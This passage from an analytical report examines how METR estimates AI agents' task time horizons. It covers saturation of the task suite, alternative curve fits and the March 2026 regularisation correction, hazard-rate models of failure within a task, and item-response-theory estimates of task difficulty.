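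The 80% horizon is less affected by the shortage of long tasks, at least for now. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads Mythos Preview's 80% horizon off METR's chart as four hours, and the suite still has a fair number of tasks longer than that. However, the 80% horizon comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, so an error in the slope affects it too.

### Would a bigger benchmark solve the problem?

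In April 2026, before METR had published a figure for Mythos Preview, critics on an online forum argued that METR needed a bigger benchmark. Like Goel, they objected that most of its tasks are too easy to help locate a strong model's horizon. Opus 4.6 succeeded 94% of the time on tasks of 16 minutes to 1.1 hours. They also complained that METR's chart cut off the top of Opus 4.6's interval, which hid the possibility that the model was a year ahead of the trend. They wanted new tasks of 16 hours to five days and thought METR had the money to make them.

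The critics predicted that METR's intervals would be too wide to show a significant lead for Mythos Preview over Opus 4.6. The two intervals overlap almost completely. The difference could still be significant, since both models attempted the same tasks, but readers couldn't tell that from the chart.

A METR researcher replied that the shortage of long tasks was a real problem and that the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 was too long for TH1.1 to measure accurately. Like Kwa and colleagues, the researcher defended comparisons between models. This defence is weaker for models that solve nearly all the tasks, because a few tasks can favour one model, as the refit without public tasks showed for Opus 4.6.

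The researcher said that METR was already working on longer tasks and that money was not the only obstacle. METR and the research group Epoch AI had built a suite called MirrorCode, in which models rebuild existing software. Opus 4.6 reimplemented a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a task Epoch believed would take a human engineer weeks. But the tasks turned out to be less representative than those in TH1.1, and models had partly saturated the suite before it was finished.

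Timing people on such tasks would add to the cost. About half of the attempts on the original suite succeeded. At that rate, three successful timings of a 40-hour task would take about six attempts, or 240 hours if failed attempts take as long as successful ones. Fifty such tasks would take 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work. The total would probably be higher, because people are likely to succeed less often on longer tasks.

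In another reply, a participant predicted that the cost of making and timing tasks would grow exponentially with their length, while their validity would fall because most work that takes people more than 16 hours is not fully self-contained. The participant expected that at some point the time horizon in its original form would no longer be worth maintaining. METR's definition also makes long tasks harder to create, because a task must be a coherent unit that nobody could trivially split up. A thousand one-hour maths problems, for example, do not make a thousand-hour task. One commenter doubted that the existing long tasks meet this standard and described a 16-hour task as basically two eight-hour tasks joined together.

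### What has replaced the suite

Some analysts now infer horizons from other measures. Naam describes a rule of thumb based on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among models that METR has measured, about five points on the index corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd, founder of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, used a similar index from Anthropic to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. These figures avoid the ceiling of TH1.1 only by assuming that the relationship between index score and horizon continues above it, so they aren't independent evidence that the horizon trend has continued.

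METR has meanwhile turned to smaller sets of difficult tasks. It tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five, one of them about conceptual arguments, to help determine whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. Answering that question does not require a time horizon in hours.

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues, whose title describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure", added longer tasks to the horizon chart. According to Newsroom America, the human times for the much longer tasks are estimates. The update therefore raises the chart's ceiling but keeps, and perhaps increases, the uncertainty about how long the longest tasks take people. A month earlier, Nguyen and Fithian had advised readers to interpret horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially when benchmarks grow to include longer tasks.

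The open-ended tasks in the update can be too hard, which is the opposite problem from saturation. Every model failed at designing useful evaluations, so that task distinguishes between models no better than one they all solve. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which leaves room for a later model to show improvement.

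## Does the shape of the fitted success curve change the results?

Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the newest models' 50% horizons by up to about a third but changes the long-run trend much less. METR's logistic curve has only two parameters, the horizon h and the slope β, so results on tasks of every length affect where it reaches 50%, and failures on very easy tasks have a surprisingly large effect.

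### Failures on easy tasks

The logistic curve quickly approaches 100% as tasks get shorter. For a model with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 1, it predicts success on 99.9% of one-minute tasks, but real agents fail easy tasks more often than that.

Maximum likelihood penalizes such failures heavily. The penalty for each run is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the curve gave to the outcome. A failure adds 0.69 if the curve predicted a 50% chance of success and 6.9 if it predicted 99.9%. Barry's note for METR gives the example of an agent that passes only 90% of a group of tasks on which the curve predicts 99.9%. For that group, the curve would score no better than one that predicted 50%, and a curve that predicted 90% would halve the penalty. Because the curve has two parameters, the main way for the fit to lower its prediction for short tasks is to flatten the whole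 curve.

Flattening the curve also raises its predictions for long tasks. At the best-fitting value of h, the curve's average predicted success rate equals the model's actual average (both weighted as in the fit), so lower predictions on short tasks require higher ones on long tasks. Failures on easy tasks therefore lengthen a strong model's 50% horizon, which falls among the long tasks, and shorten its 80% horizon, which falls among shorter ones.

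Barry tested how much this matters by editing Claude Opus 4.6's results to show it passing every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 hours, and its 80% horizon almost doubled, from about 70 minutes to over two hours (TH1.1, after the correction of 3 March 2026). These figures imply that the slope rose from about 0.6 to more than 0.9.

The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, yet they give a shorter 50% horizon. This is awkward for a measure of ability, because a model could shorten its horizon by becoming more reliable on easy tasks. Among the models Barry tested, only Opus 4.6 lost much of its 50% horizon this way, probably because its horizon was closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

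Most of the failures responsible are probably on HCAST tasks that take people one to 15 minutes. In TH1.0 the best models passed nearly all the SWAA tasks, which take people only seconds, and Barry found that dropping SWAA from TH1.1 changed horizons by less than 10%.

The test does not show that the true horizon of Opus 4.6 is nine hours. Some of the flatness is real, because tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for models. A curve of success against human time averages over those differences, which flattens it. In a forum comment, Barry notes that METR's fit should absorb this variation into the shape of its logistic curve without modelling it explicitly.

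### The correction of 3 March 2026

The penalty that METR removed on 3 March 2026 had also been flattening the curves. Instead of the weighted sum of log-probabilities alone, METR's code maximised

C × (weighted sum) − β²

with C set to 10. Statisticians call such a penalty regularisation and use it to stop a fit from following noise in the data. This one favoured slopes close to zero, which Barry considers poorly motivated, since there is no reason to expect that a task's length makes no difference.

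The penalty's effect depended on how strong the model was. It lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models, which pass most of the suite and so have their 50% points among the long tasks. It shortened the horizons of weak models, which fail most of the suite and so have their 50% points among the short tasks, where flattening lowers the curve. Horizons for models in between changed little. The 80% horizons came out too short for nearly all models.

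The correction lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 11 hours 59 minutes (TH1.1). METR's code still contains the penalty, but with C set to 100,000 it has no practical effect.

Kwa and colleagues checked for this problem in the original paper by varying the strength of the penalty from 0.01 to 0.2, and reported that the trend was not sensitive to it. (If their parameter is 1/C, as is common, METR's setting was 0.1.) The check was sound at the time because the best model had a horizon under two hours, near the middle of the suite's task lengths on a logarithmic scale, where flattening the curve moves the 50% point least. A year later, the best model's horizon was near the long end of the suite, and the same setting caused a noticeable error.

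### Other curves

After the correction, Barry refitted the results of 20 models with 11 alternative methods, each of which reduces the influence of failures on easy tasks. He did not spend long on any of them and warns that some may be badly configured or contain mistakes.

One option is to fit a single slope for all models. Barry reasoned that any penalty on the slopes should pull them towards their average. He found that predictions of held-out data kept improving as he strengthened that pull, so he included the extreme case of a single slope.

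Another option is to use a curve that predicts occasional failures on trivial tasks. The "reliability ceiling" multiplies the logistic's predictions by 0.995, a figure Barry based loosely on research in which people fail trivial tasks once in 100 to 200 attempts. The Cauchy curve, ½ + arctan(x)/π, approaches 100% much more slowly than the logistic. If both curves predict 80% success on tasks one-tenth as long as the horizon, the logistic predicts 98% on tasks 1/640 as long as the horizon and the Cauchy predicts 92%.

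The Weibull curve, which Gus Hamilton had already fitted to METR's data, comes from survival analysis and treats an agent's failure as a death. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that no Weibull or logistic horizon curve can rule out a risk of failure that rises as an agent works through a task, although the Weibull curve can appear to show how that risk changes.

Other methods keep the curve but change how the fit penalises its errors. Minimising squared error, which Barry tried with both the logistic and the Cauchy, limits the penalty for any single failure. It penalises a failure four times as heavily when the curve predicted a 99.9% chance of success as when it predicted 50%, compared with ten times under maximum likelihood.

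Barry also combined the reliability ceiling with a beta-binomial statistical model, which allows a model's runs on the same task to be correlated. He set the correlation to 0.1, which is probably too low. At that value, six runs on a task at the horizon would all agree about 9% of the time, far less often than GPT-5's runs did.

The last four methods assume no formula for the curve:

- a local linear fit, which uses the nearest half of the data for each point;
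- a monotone spline, a smooth curve with 15 joints that can only fall as tasks get longer;
- an isotonic fit, the best-fitting curve of any shape that never rises;
- a rolling average over tasks within a factor of two in length.

Kwa's January note for METR says a monotone spline would be better than the logistic. METR had not used one because the 80% horizon was originally only a robustness check, simple methods are easier to understand, more complex fits take longer to run, and the suite has too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters.

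For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differ by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and about 2 in the 80% horizon. Nearly all of the difference comes from shorter 50% horizons and longer 80% horizons than METR's. The table gives approximate figures for four of the fits, without correction for errors in the human times. These figures are worked back from the percentages Barry reports for SIMEX, a method that corrects for those errors.

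| Curve for Opus 4.6 (TH1.1, after the correction) | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slope for each model (METR) | 12 h | 1 h 10 min |
| Logistic with reliability ceiling | 11 h 15 min | 1 h 15 min |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 10 min |
| Logistic, common slope | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 35 min |

METR's flattened curve for Opus 4.6 already predicts a failure rate of about 2% on one-minute tasks, so a ceiling that allows for a 0.5% failure rate changes little. The Weibull also changes little because it differs from the logistic mainly on long tasks. The common slope has the largest effect of the four. The two horizons in its row imply a β of about 0.84, compared with 0.6 when Opus 4.6 has its own slope.

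All these 50% horizons are well inside METR's interval for the model. But that interval doesn't include uncertainty about the shape of the curve, and other shapes mostly give shorter 50% horizons.

The disagreement grows at higher success rates. The p-horizon formula gives Opus 4.6 a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds with its own slope and about two minutes with the common slope. METR does not report 99% horizons, partly because they would be much more sensitive to choices of method and to broken tasks, according to its results page.

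### Which curve predicts best?

Barry compared the curves by how well they predict results left out of the fit. For each pair of a model and a task family, he refitted each curve without that model's runs on the family, predicted the model's success on those tasks, and measured the error with the log score and squared error. He then combined the errors using the same family weights as METR's main fit. Leaving out one task at a time would have been too lenient, because results on closely related tasks would have stayed in the fit.

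The logistic with a common slope had the lowest error on both measures. The Weibull, the local linear fit and most of the other logistic fits did similarly well. Barry does not list the Cauchy curves, the monotone spline, the isotonic fit or the rolling average among the good performers.

The common slope probably performs better because it has fewer parameters to estimate. With 20 models, separate slopes require 40 parameters and a common slope requires 21. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to maths problems, describes separate slopes as more flexible but requiring an extra parameter per model. The extra parameters help only if the models' true slopes differ by more than the error in estimating them, and a few unlucky failures can change one model's estimated slope considerably.

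Kwa and colleagues had gone partway in this direction. Standard item response theory often gives each question its own slope, but they gave one to each model, partly because they had far fewer models than tasks.

Barry's test may favour the common slope slightly, because other models' runs on the held-out family still help set that slope. Nguyen and Fithian avoided this by holding out whole groups of families for all models at once. They used four scores, each with three task weightings. Two of the scores assess the 50% and 80% horizons directly, by penalising failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and successes on longer ones. The common slope did better than separate slopes on 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception was the direct score for the 50% horizon with every task weighted equally, which is close to the figure most readers care about, but the common slope did better on that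 score under both weightings that account for task families.

They also suggest that Barry's spline did poorly because he fitted a separate spline for each model. Their single spline, shared by all models, beat the common-slope logistic.

A common slope also removes the awkward result from Barry's 15-minute test. If the slope is fixed, passing more tasks of any length can only lengthen a model's horizon. But a common slope also makes every model's 80% horizon the same fraction of its 50% horizon, about a fifth with a β of 0.84. The fit could not show that a new model had become much more reliable on short tasks without improving on long ones, though that would be important progress for many practical uses.

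The common slope predicts better overall, which favours it as a default but only weakly supports a horizon of eight hours over twelve for Opus 4.6. The model's own curve predicts 81% success on one-hour tasks and 46% on 16-hour tasks, while the common slope predicts 86% and 37%. Five tasks of 16 hours or more are too few to distinguish 46% from 37%. METR's old penalised fit also predicted about as well as the corrected one, although their horizon estimates can differ by 20%.

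Gulyas (2026), in *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, disagrees with Barry about isotonic fits. Gulyas fitted isotonic and logistic curves to 18 models, and the isotonic fit had 8% lower squared error and 2% lower log score on held-out data. The source is an unreviewed personal web page, and the comparison depends on how Gulyas divided the data. Flexible curves gain an advantage if tasks from the same family appear in both the fitted and held-out parts, an overlap that Barry's method prevents.

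### Single models and the trend

Gulyas's results also show that the choice of curve has little effect on the trend. For models released from March 2023 to December 2025, the doubling time of the 50% horizon was 121 days with logistic curves and 130 days with isotonic ones. For the 80% horizon, it was 121 days with logistic curves and 111 days with isotonic ones. The horizons of individual models changed much more. Gulyas's isotonic horizon for GPT-5 is 1.8 hours, about half of METR's 3.6 hours (TH1.1, before the correction).

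The trend line also fits isotonic horizons less closely, explaining 85% of the variation in the logarithms of the 50% horizons, compared with 92% for logistic horizons. An isotonic curve falls in steps, so a small change in the data can make the 50% point jump.

Commenters on *How to game the METR plot* reached a similar conclusion with cruder methods. One wrote that the logistic function is "not load-bearing" for the horizon calculation. A METR researcher replaced the logistic with a straight line and still found exponential growth, though some fits were very bad and had huge error bars.

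Comparing two models gives a rough estimate of how a common slope affects the doubling time. The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 (TH1.1, before the correction) to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling about every 138 days. If Opus 4.6's horizon is lowered to 8 hours 20 minutes and GPT-4's stays the same, the doubling time is about 148 days. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the same change lengthens the doubling time from about 97 days to 113.

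These differences are small compared with the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, but the alternative curves generally shorten the newest models' 50% horizons and change older models' horizons less, which slightly slows estimated recent growth. Removing the penalty also slowed estimated growth, because the penalty had lengthened the horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones. A better curve would probably lengthen the shortest recent doubling times somewhat, such as METR's 89 days (TH1.1, before the correction).

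The level of the 80% horizon is less certain than its trend. Barry's alternatives raise it by up to 100% for recent models. His separate Bayesian version, fitted to TH1.0 data, also gave recent leading models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, and its 50% horizons were often somewhat longer too. He attributes part of the increase to using only tasks with measured human times. Lengthening every model's 80% horizon by the same factor would not change the doubling time. But removing the penalty affected the 80% horizons of earlier models more than those of recent ones, so part of the adjustment does affect the trend.

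METR had not changed its method by early September 2026, when its METR results page still described a separate logistic fit for each agent.

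## Can the success curve show how agents fail during a task?

A success curve alone cannot show how agents fail during a task, because agents whose risk of failure falls, stays level or rises as they work can all produce the same curve. METR scores each run only as a pass or a fail, not by when it went wrong, so analysts have to infer the risk during a task by comparing tasks of different lengths. How the risk changes matters to anyone who wants to give agents longer jobs, because long tasks are less risky than their length suggests if the risk falls after the early stages, and more risky if errors accumulate.

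### A constant hazard

The hazard rate is the probability of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. For agents, analysts measure it per minute of the time a human needs for the task, not per minute that the agent runs. If an agent with a constant hazard reaches the last minute of a task, it is as likely to fail then as it was in the first minute.

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford found that this simplest case fits METR's TH1.0 results fairly well, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Under a constant hazard, the chance of success halves with every fixed amount of human time, as the number of atoms does in radioactive decay:

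S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here S(t) is the probability of passing a task that takes people t minutes, and h is the 50% horizon, which is now also the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing each of two separate eight-hour tasks has a 25% chance of finishing one 16-hour task.

Ord suggests that tasks consist of many steps, that failing any one of them fails the task, and that current agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. If so, an agent's hazard, meaning its chance of failing per unit of time, would be constant, and its 80% horizon should be about 32% of its 50% horizon. METR's TH1.0 figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 25%. A constant hazard would also explain why the two horizons double at the same pace, since halving the hazard doubles both. But Ord only compared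 curves for six agents, found that his fitted some better than METR's and others worse, and left a formal test to later work.

People did not fit the pattern. They passed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half, so a constant hazard predicts a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but they still passed more than 20%. Ord thought that people might be better at correcting mistakes, or that METR's human curve might combine people of different abilities. He warned in a footnote that something similar could happen with agents, because some tasks may be harder than others per minute of human time.

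### A declining hazard

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change over time:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

The parameter s sets the time scale, and κ (kappa) sets the shape. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls during the task if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton estimated that κ was below 1 for every model, at 0.6 to 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. The human estimate fits Ord's observation well, because a curve with that shape and a 50% success rate at an hour and a half gives 22% at 12 hours.

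This changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he wrote that agents probably have no half-life and that their hazard falls as a task goes on. He found it decisive that κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He also noted that κ had changed little as models improved, and that progress had come from a lower hazard at every point in the task.

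Claude Opus 4.5 had a long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon. A lower κ, closer to the human value, would produce this pattern, yet the model's estimated κ was similar to that of other models. Ord was not sure why, and suggested only that the data for any one model might be too sparse and noisy.

### Mixed tasks produce the same curve

In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, takes up Ord's old footnote and shows that we can't tell from a falling curve of this kind whether the hazard declines within a task. Suppose, in an example invented for this report, that half the tasks of every length are hard for an agent and half are easy. The agent's hazard is constant on each kind, with a half-life of one hour on the hard tasks and eight hours on the easy ones.

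| Human time | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Success on all tasks | Apparent failure rate per hour since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 92% | 71% | 29% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 84% | 55% | 23% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 71% | 38% | 16% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 16 hours | 0% | 25% | 13% | 8% |

The apparent failure rate falls from 29% to 8% an hour, although the agent's hazard is constant within each task. At longer lengths almost all the remaining successes are on easy tasks, so the average failure rate looks lower. A Weibull curve through the one-hour and eight-hour results has a κ of 0.67, within Hamilton's range for the best models, and is within four percentage points of the results in the other three rows.

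Demographers have known this effect for decades. It arises in populations because the frailest members die first. Zhao proves a general version for horizon curves. Any METR-style logistic curve with a slope β of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, or from tasks whose hazard rises, however steeply, given a suitable spread of difficulty. The curve can only show that k, the true shape within a task, is at least β, or at least κ for a Weibull curve. A fitted κ of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a k of 0.6, 1 or 2.

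Steep curves are more informative, because no mixture of constant hazards can produce a curve with β above 1. On such a curve, the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon.

### How repeated runs help

METR's repeated runs of each task provide information that the curve doesn't. Let S be the probability that a single run succeeds on tasks of a given length. If all those tasks were equally hard, two runs of the same task would both succeed with probability S². If the agent always solved some of the tasks and never solved the others, that probability would be S. The observed rate shows how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and therefore how much of the curve's flattening comes from mixing easier and harder tasks.

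The example shows how to turn this into a test. On one-hour tasks, two runs both succeed 25% of the time on hard tasks and 84% on easy ones, which averages 55%. That is exactly the success rate of a single run on two-hour tasks. It has to be, because with a constant hazard two runs of one hour expose the agent to the same risk as one run of two hours. In Zhao's statistical model the general rule is

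probability that two runs both succeed at t = S(2^(1/k) × t)

so the test is to find how many times longer a task must be for one run to do as badly as a pair. Call this number the stretch. It is 2 under a constant hazard, more than 2 if the hazard declines during a task and less than 2 if it rises.

Runs of the same agent on the same task agree very often, as Nguyen and Fithian's count of unanimous results showed, so the stretch must be small. A preprint by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, supports this. He found that the 50% horizon when four runs must all succeed is about 2.3 times shorter than for one run in TH1.0, and about 2.4 times shorter in TH1.1. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

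### What the reanalysis found

Zhao applied the test to METR's public records of individual runs, which cover 33 models in TH1.0 and 20 in TH1.1. In more than 600 combinations of model and analysis, no 95% interval was entirely within the range that indicates a declining hazard. Zhao describes this as a failure to detect a decline, which is weaker than evidence that there is none.

The result was more definite for the strongest models in TH1.0, the five with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes in Zhao's own fits: o4-mini, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Their estimated stretches are between about 1.2 and 1.35, and the highest upper limit is about 1.7, so all five point to a rising hazard. These figures use only pairs of runs from batches that METR started at different times, because runs launched together might agree for reasons such as a shared infrastructure fault, which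 would look like a rising hazard in the test.

The evidence from TH1.1 is less stable. The table shows how many of the strongest models, among those Zhao could make an estimate for, have an interval entirely on the rising-hazard side.

| Data used | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
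| Only tasks with estimated human times | No estimate | 0 of 6 |

Using fewer tasks widens the intervals, which could explain some of the lost results, but the estimates also change. Across all eligible TH1.1 models, the median stretch is about 1.6 with all tasks, 1.7 with measured times only and 2.0 with estimated times only, though the set of models varies. Zhao names errors in the human times and a changing mix of tasks as possible reasons, without settling on either.

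The mix of tasks seems a more likely explanation than random errors in the human times. Those errors generally increase the stretch, so they could explain why tasks with estimated times give a higher figure than tasks with measured ones, but not why the two kinds together give a lower figure than either kind alone. Combining them can distort the estimate if their proportions change with task length, and in TH1.1 they do, since METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks.

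In TH1.0, the estimated β is above 1 for 15 of the 32 eligible models, including o3 and GPT-5. For these models, the curve alone suggests that the hazard rises for at least part of the task. In TH1.1, β is above 1 for only one model in 20. Zhao gives no intervals for these slopes.

### Assumptions that the data cannot check

The rising hazard depends on several conditions. Zhao states that METR's data cannot verify them:

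- Runs on the same task are independent once the task's difficulty is fixed. Using different batches relaxes this but does not remove anything that makes runs agree across batches.
- The spread of difficulty is the same among short tasks and long ones.
- METR's scheduling, its decisions to rerun tasks and its exclusion of runs with fatal errors have nothing to do with whether the agent would have passed. The number of runs a task gets must not depend on difficulty in a way that changes with length.
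- Changes in the mix of task sources with length do not distort the comparison.
- The success curve really is logistic. Zhao tried a more flexible curve, but its intervals were too wide to say anything.
- A task that takes a person one hour behaves like the first hour of a longer task.

The second condition is hard to believe for a suite that combines one-step actions, security contests and eight-hour research problems. The last condition is needed to draw conclusions about failure *during* a task, because METR never observes the same task at two lengths. Without it, the result means only that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time humans need to complete it. Compounding errors would produce that pattern, but so would long tasks that require skills short ones don't.

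The work itself also calls for caution. Zhao did not correct for the large number of intervals. Zhao also discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code, and takes responsibility for having checked the proofs and results. The proof that one curve fits many hazards is much safer than the finding of a rising hazard, because it rests on classical theorems and does not depend on any of the conditions about METR's runs.

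Zhao proposes settling the question by running agents repeatedly on nested versions of one task, such as its first hour, its first two hours and the whole task. Researchers could also insert errors on purpose and see whether agents recover.

Recording when an agent fails removes the need to infer the timing from a success curve. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent has to keep waiting through a simulated period of about 20 minutes and fails if it chooses to eat. GPT-4o-mini had a low, nearly flat hazard. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B failed mostly in the first two or three minutes. Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small-2505 had an early peak and a second rise after minute 14, which no Weibull curve can produce because its hazard cannot both rise and fall. This task is very different from debugging software, so the shapes may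 not carry over, but the differences between models are a reason to doubt that all agents share one pattern.

### What this means for forecasts

Pranay Mahendrakar's October 2026 preprint, *Three hazards under one horizon*, claims in its subtitle that the 50% trend barely depends on which account of failure is right, but that every high-reliability forecast does depend on it. According to Zhao's summary, the paper argues that constant hazards, failures at single steps and METR's logistic curve describe different levels of the same data. That is compatible with the first claim, which the refits support. Barry's Weibull curve put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 within 10% of METR's (TH1.1, after the correction of 3 March 2026), because any curve that fits the data has to pass close to the same point in the middle.

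High-reliability horizons do differ greatly between curves. Ord reports that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what the logistic curve gives, and that the data cannot show which is right. A constant hazard would put the 99% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about ten minutes, against about 20 seconds on METR's own curve (both from the 12-hour horizon in TH1.1, after the correction). That gap is nearly five doublings, which is about one year of progress at METR's doubling time of 89 days (TH1.1, before the correction) or about three years at 207 days (TH1.0).

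The word "every" is too strong, though. A forecast of the average success rate on METR's suite depends on the tail of the success curve. Two agents with the same curve have the same 99% horizon, even if their hazards differ within tasks. If the curve keeps the same shape from one generation of models to the next, the 99% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon but reaches any given task length later.

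How an agent fails matters a great deal for a particular job. The hypothetical agent above has a 99% horizon of about seven minutes on easy tasks and under one minute on hard ones, but someone who knew only its average curve would expect about a minute and a half. Mahendrakar recommends publishing the distribution of success rates on individual tasks, measured over repeated attempts. An employer with one kind of work in mind would learn more from that distribution than from a single horizon.

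## Does the time a human needs measure how hard a task is for an AI?

The time people need is a good guide to how hard tasks are for an AI model across METR's whole suite, which runs from one-second steps to 30-hour projects, but a poor guide to how hard any single task is. By one estimate, a task that takes people an hour could easily be as hard for a model as an average task of 13 minutes or of nearly five hours. In some other kinds of work, task length predicts a model's success so weakly that a time horizon means very little.

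### Tasks of the same length

METR's formula uses only the time a human needs for a task, so it gives an agent the same chance of success on every two-hour task. Agents' actual success rates on tasks of similar length vary much more. GPT-5, for example, always passed some tasks near its horizon and always failed others. In his March 2026 note for METR, Barry calls human time "a very imperfect proxy for difficulty-for-models" and ranks it with the choice of tasks as the biggest source of uncertainty. He did not model AI difficulty separately in the note because that would have meant rebuilding METR's fit.

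Item response theory can estimate difficulty without any human times. In its standard form, the log odds that a model passes a task are

log(p/(1 − p)) = a(θ − b)

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is the task's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The fit estimates all three using only the passes and failures. A task that only the strongest models pass gets a high b, even if people finish it quickly.

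Abilities and difficulties found this way have no units. To get back to minutes and hours, an analyst adds a second equation, which ties difficulty to human time but leaves room for error:

b = c + d log t + ε

The constants c and d describe the average relationship between a task's difficulty and its human time t, and ε is the part of the difficulty that t does not explain. METR's method in effect sets ε to zero for every task.

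Jonas Moss fitted a statistical model of this kind to the TH1.1 data in February 2026. He found that one standard deviation of ε changes a task's difficulty as much as multiplying its human time by 4.7. If ε follows a bell curve, about a third of tasks are more than one standard deviation from the average for their length. A task two standard deviations harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task that takes people about 23 times longer.

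In Moss's analysis, difficulty rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, but with a wide scatter around the line. Some of that scatter has nothing to do with AI, because he treated the recorded human times as exact, so any error in them became part of the scatter term, ε.

### Typical and marginal horizons

When tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, an 80% horizon can mean two things. Moss calls them typical and marginal:

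- The typical 80% horizon is the human time at which a model has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty for its length.
- The marginal 80% horizon is the human time at which it has an 80% chance on a task picked at random from those of that length.

Suppose a third of one-hour tasks are average, a third are easy and a third are hard, and that a model's odds of success are 12 times higher on the easy tasks than on the average ones and 12 times lower on the hard ones. If it passes 80% of its attempts at the average tasks, it passes 98% on the easy ones and 25% on the hard ones, so its success rate on a random one-hour task is 68%. Success on the easy tasks can be at most 20 points above 80%, but success on the hard ones can be up to 80 points below it, so the 80% marginal horizon is shorter than the typical one. At 50% the two horizons agree, because the gains and losses balance.

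Someone deciding whether to hand a task to an agent usually needs the marginal horizon, since they don't know in advance whether the task is hard. Moss estimated both kinds of horizon and concluded that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. The table shows his figures from the TH1.1 data next to METR's. Thomas Kwa of METR read the Opus 4.5 figures from a point on Moss's chart that Kwa took to be that model.

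| Model | Typical 80% horizon (Moss) | METR's 80% horizon | Marginal 80% horizon (Moss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21 min | 15 min (TH1.0) | 0.8 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 110 min | 42 min (TH1.1, before the correction of 3 March 2026) | 5 min |

Moss had described METR's figure as a typical horizon. Kwa objected because METR fits its curve to every run on every one-hour task, including the hard ones, and never calculates the average difficulty of tasks of a given length. This makes its 80% horizon closer to a marginal one. Barry agreed and added that METR's estimate is as close to the marginal horizon as a logistic curve allows. Moss withdrew the description but still doubted that anyone could calculate a marginal horizon without explicitly averaging over the differences between tasks.

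Kwa and Barry have the better argument about the definition. A success curve is the average, or marginal, success rate at each task length. Fitting a curve to all the runs estimates that average directly, though the estimate can be poor if the curve has the wrong shape.

Moss's numbers are also hard to explain, as Kwa pointed out. Kwa expected a statistical model that accounts for differences in difficulty to give a longer marginal 80% horizon than METR's, and an even longer typical one. Moss's marginal horizons are much shorter than METR's, and the 4.7-fold spread in difficulty can't explain this by itself. If a model always passed tasks below a certain difficulty and always failed those above it, its typical 80% horizon would equal its 50% horizon. Its marginal 80% horizon would be 3.7 times shorter, because 80% of a bell curve lies below 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, and 4.7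 to the power of 0.84 is 3.7. The gap is smaller for a model whose chances fall more gradually. The gaps between typical and marginal horizons in the table are more than 20-fold, so most of each must come from some other part of Moss's fit, perhaps from letting the discrimination vary between tasks.

Raw success rates support the same conclusion. Moss estimated a marginal 80% horizon of about six minutes for the leading models of late 2025, which he found rather short. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months after the last model in his data, succeeded in 94% of its attempts at tasks that take humans 16 minutes to 1.1 hours.

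Barry's Bayesian reanalysis, which updates prior assumptions with the data, also estimates the marginal horizon. It gave recent leading models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's (TH1.0), so the two reanalyses differ from METR's results in opposite directions. Barry guesses that this is because Moss calculated the spread from all tasks, including those with only an expert's estimate of the human time, so errors in the estimates looked like differences in AI difficulty and pulled the marginal horizon down. Barry handled the estimated tasks separately and defined the horizon only for tasks that people had been timed on. Moss thought this could explain the difference.

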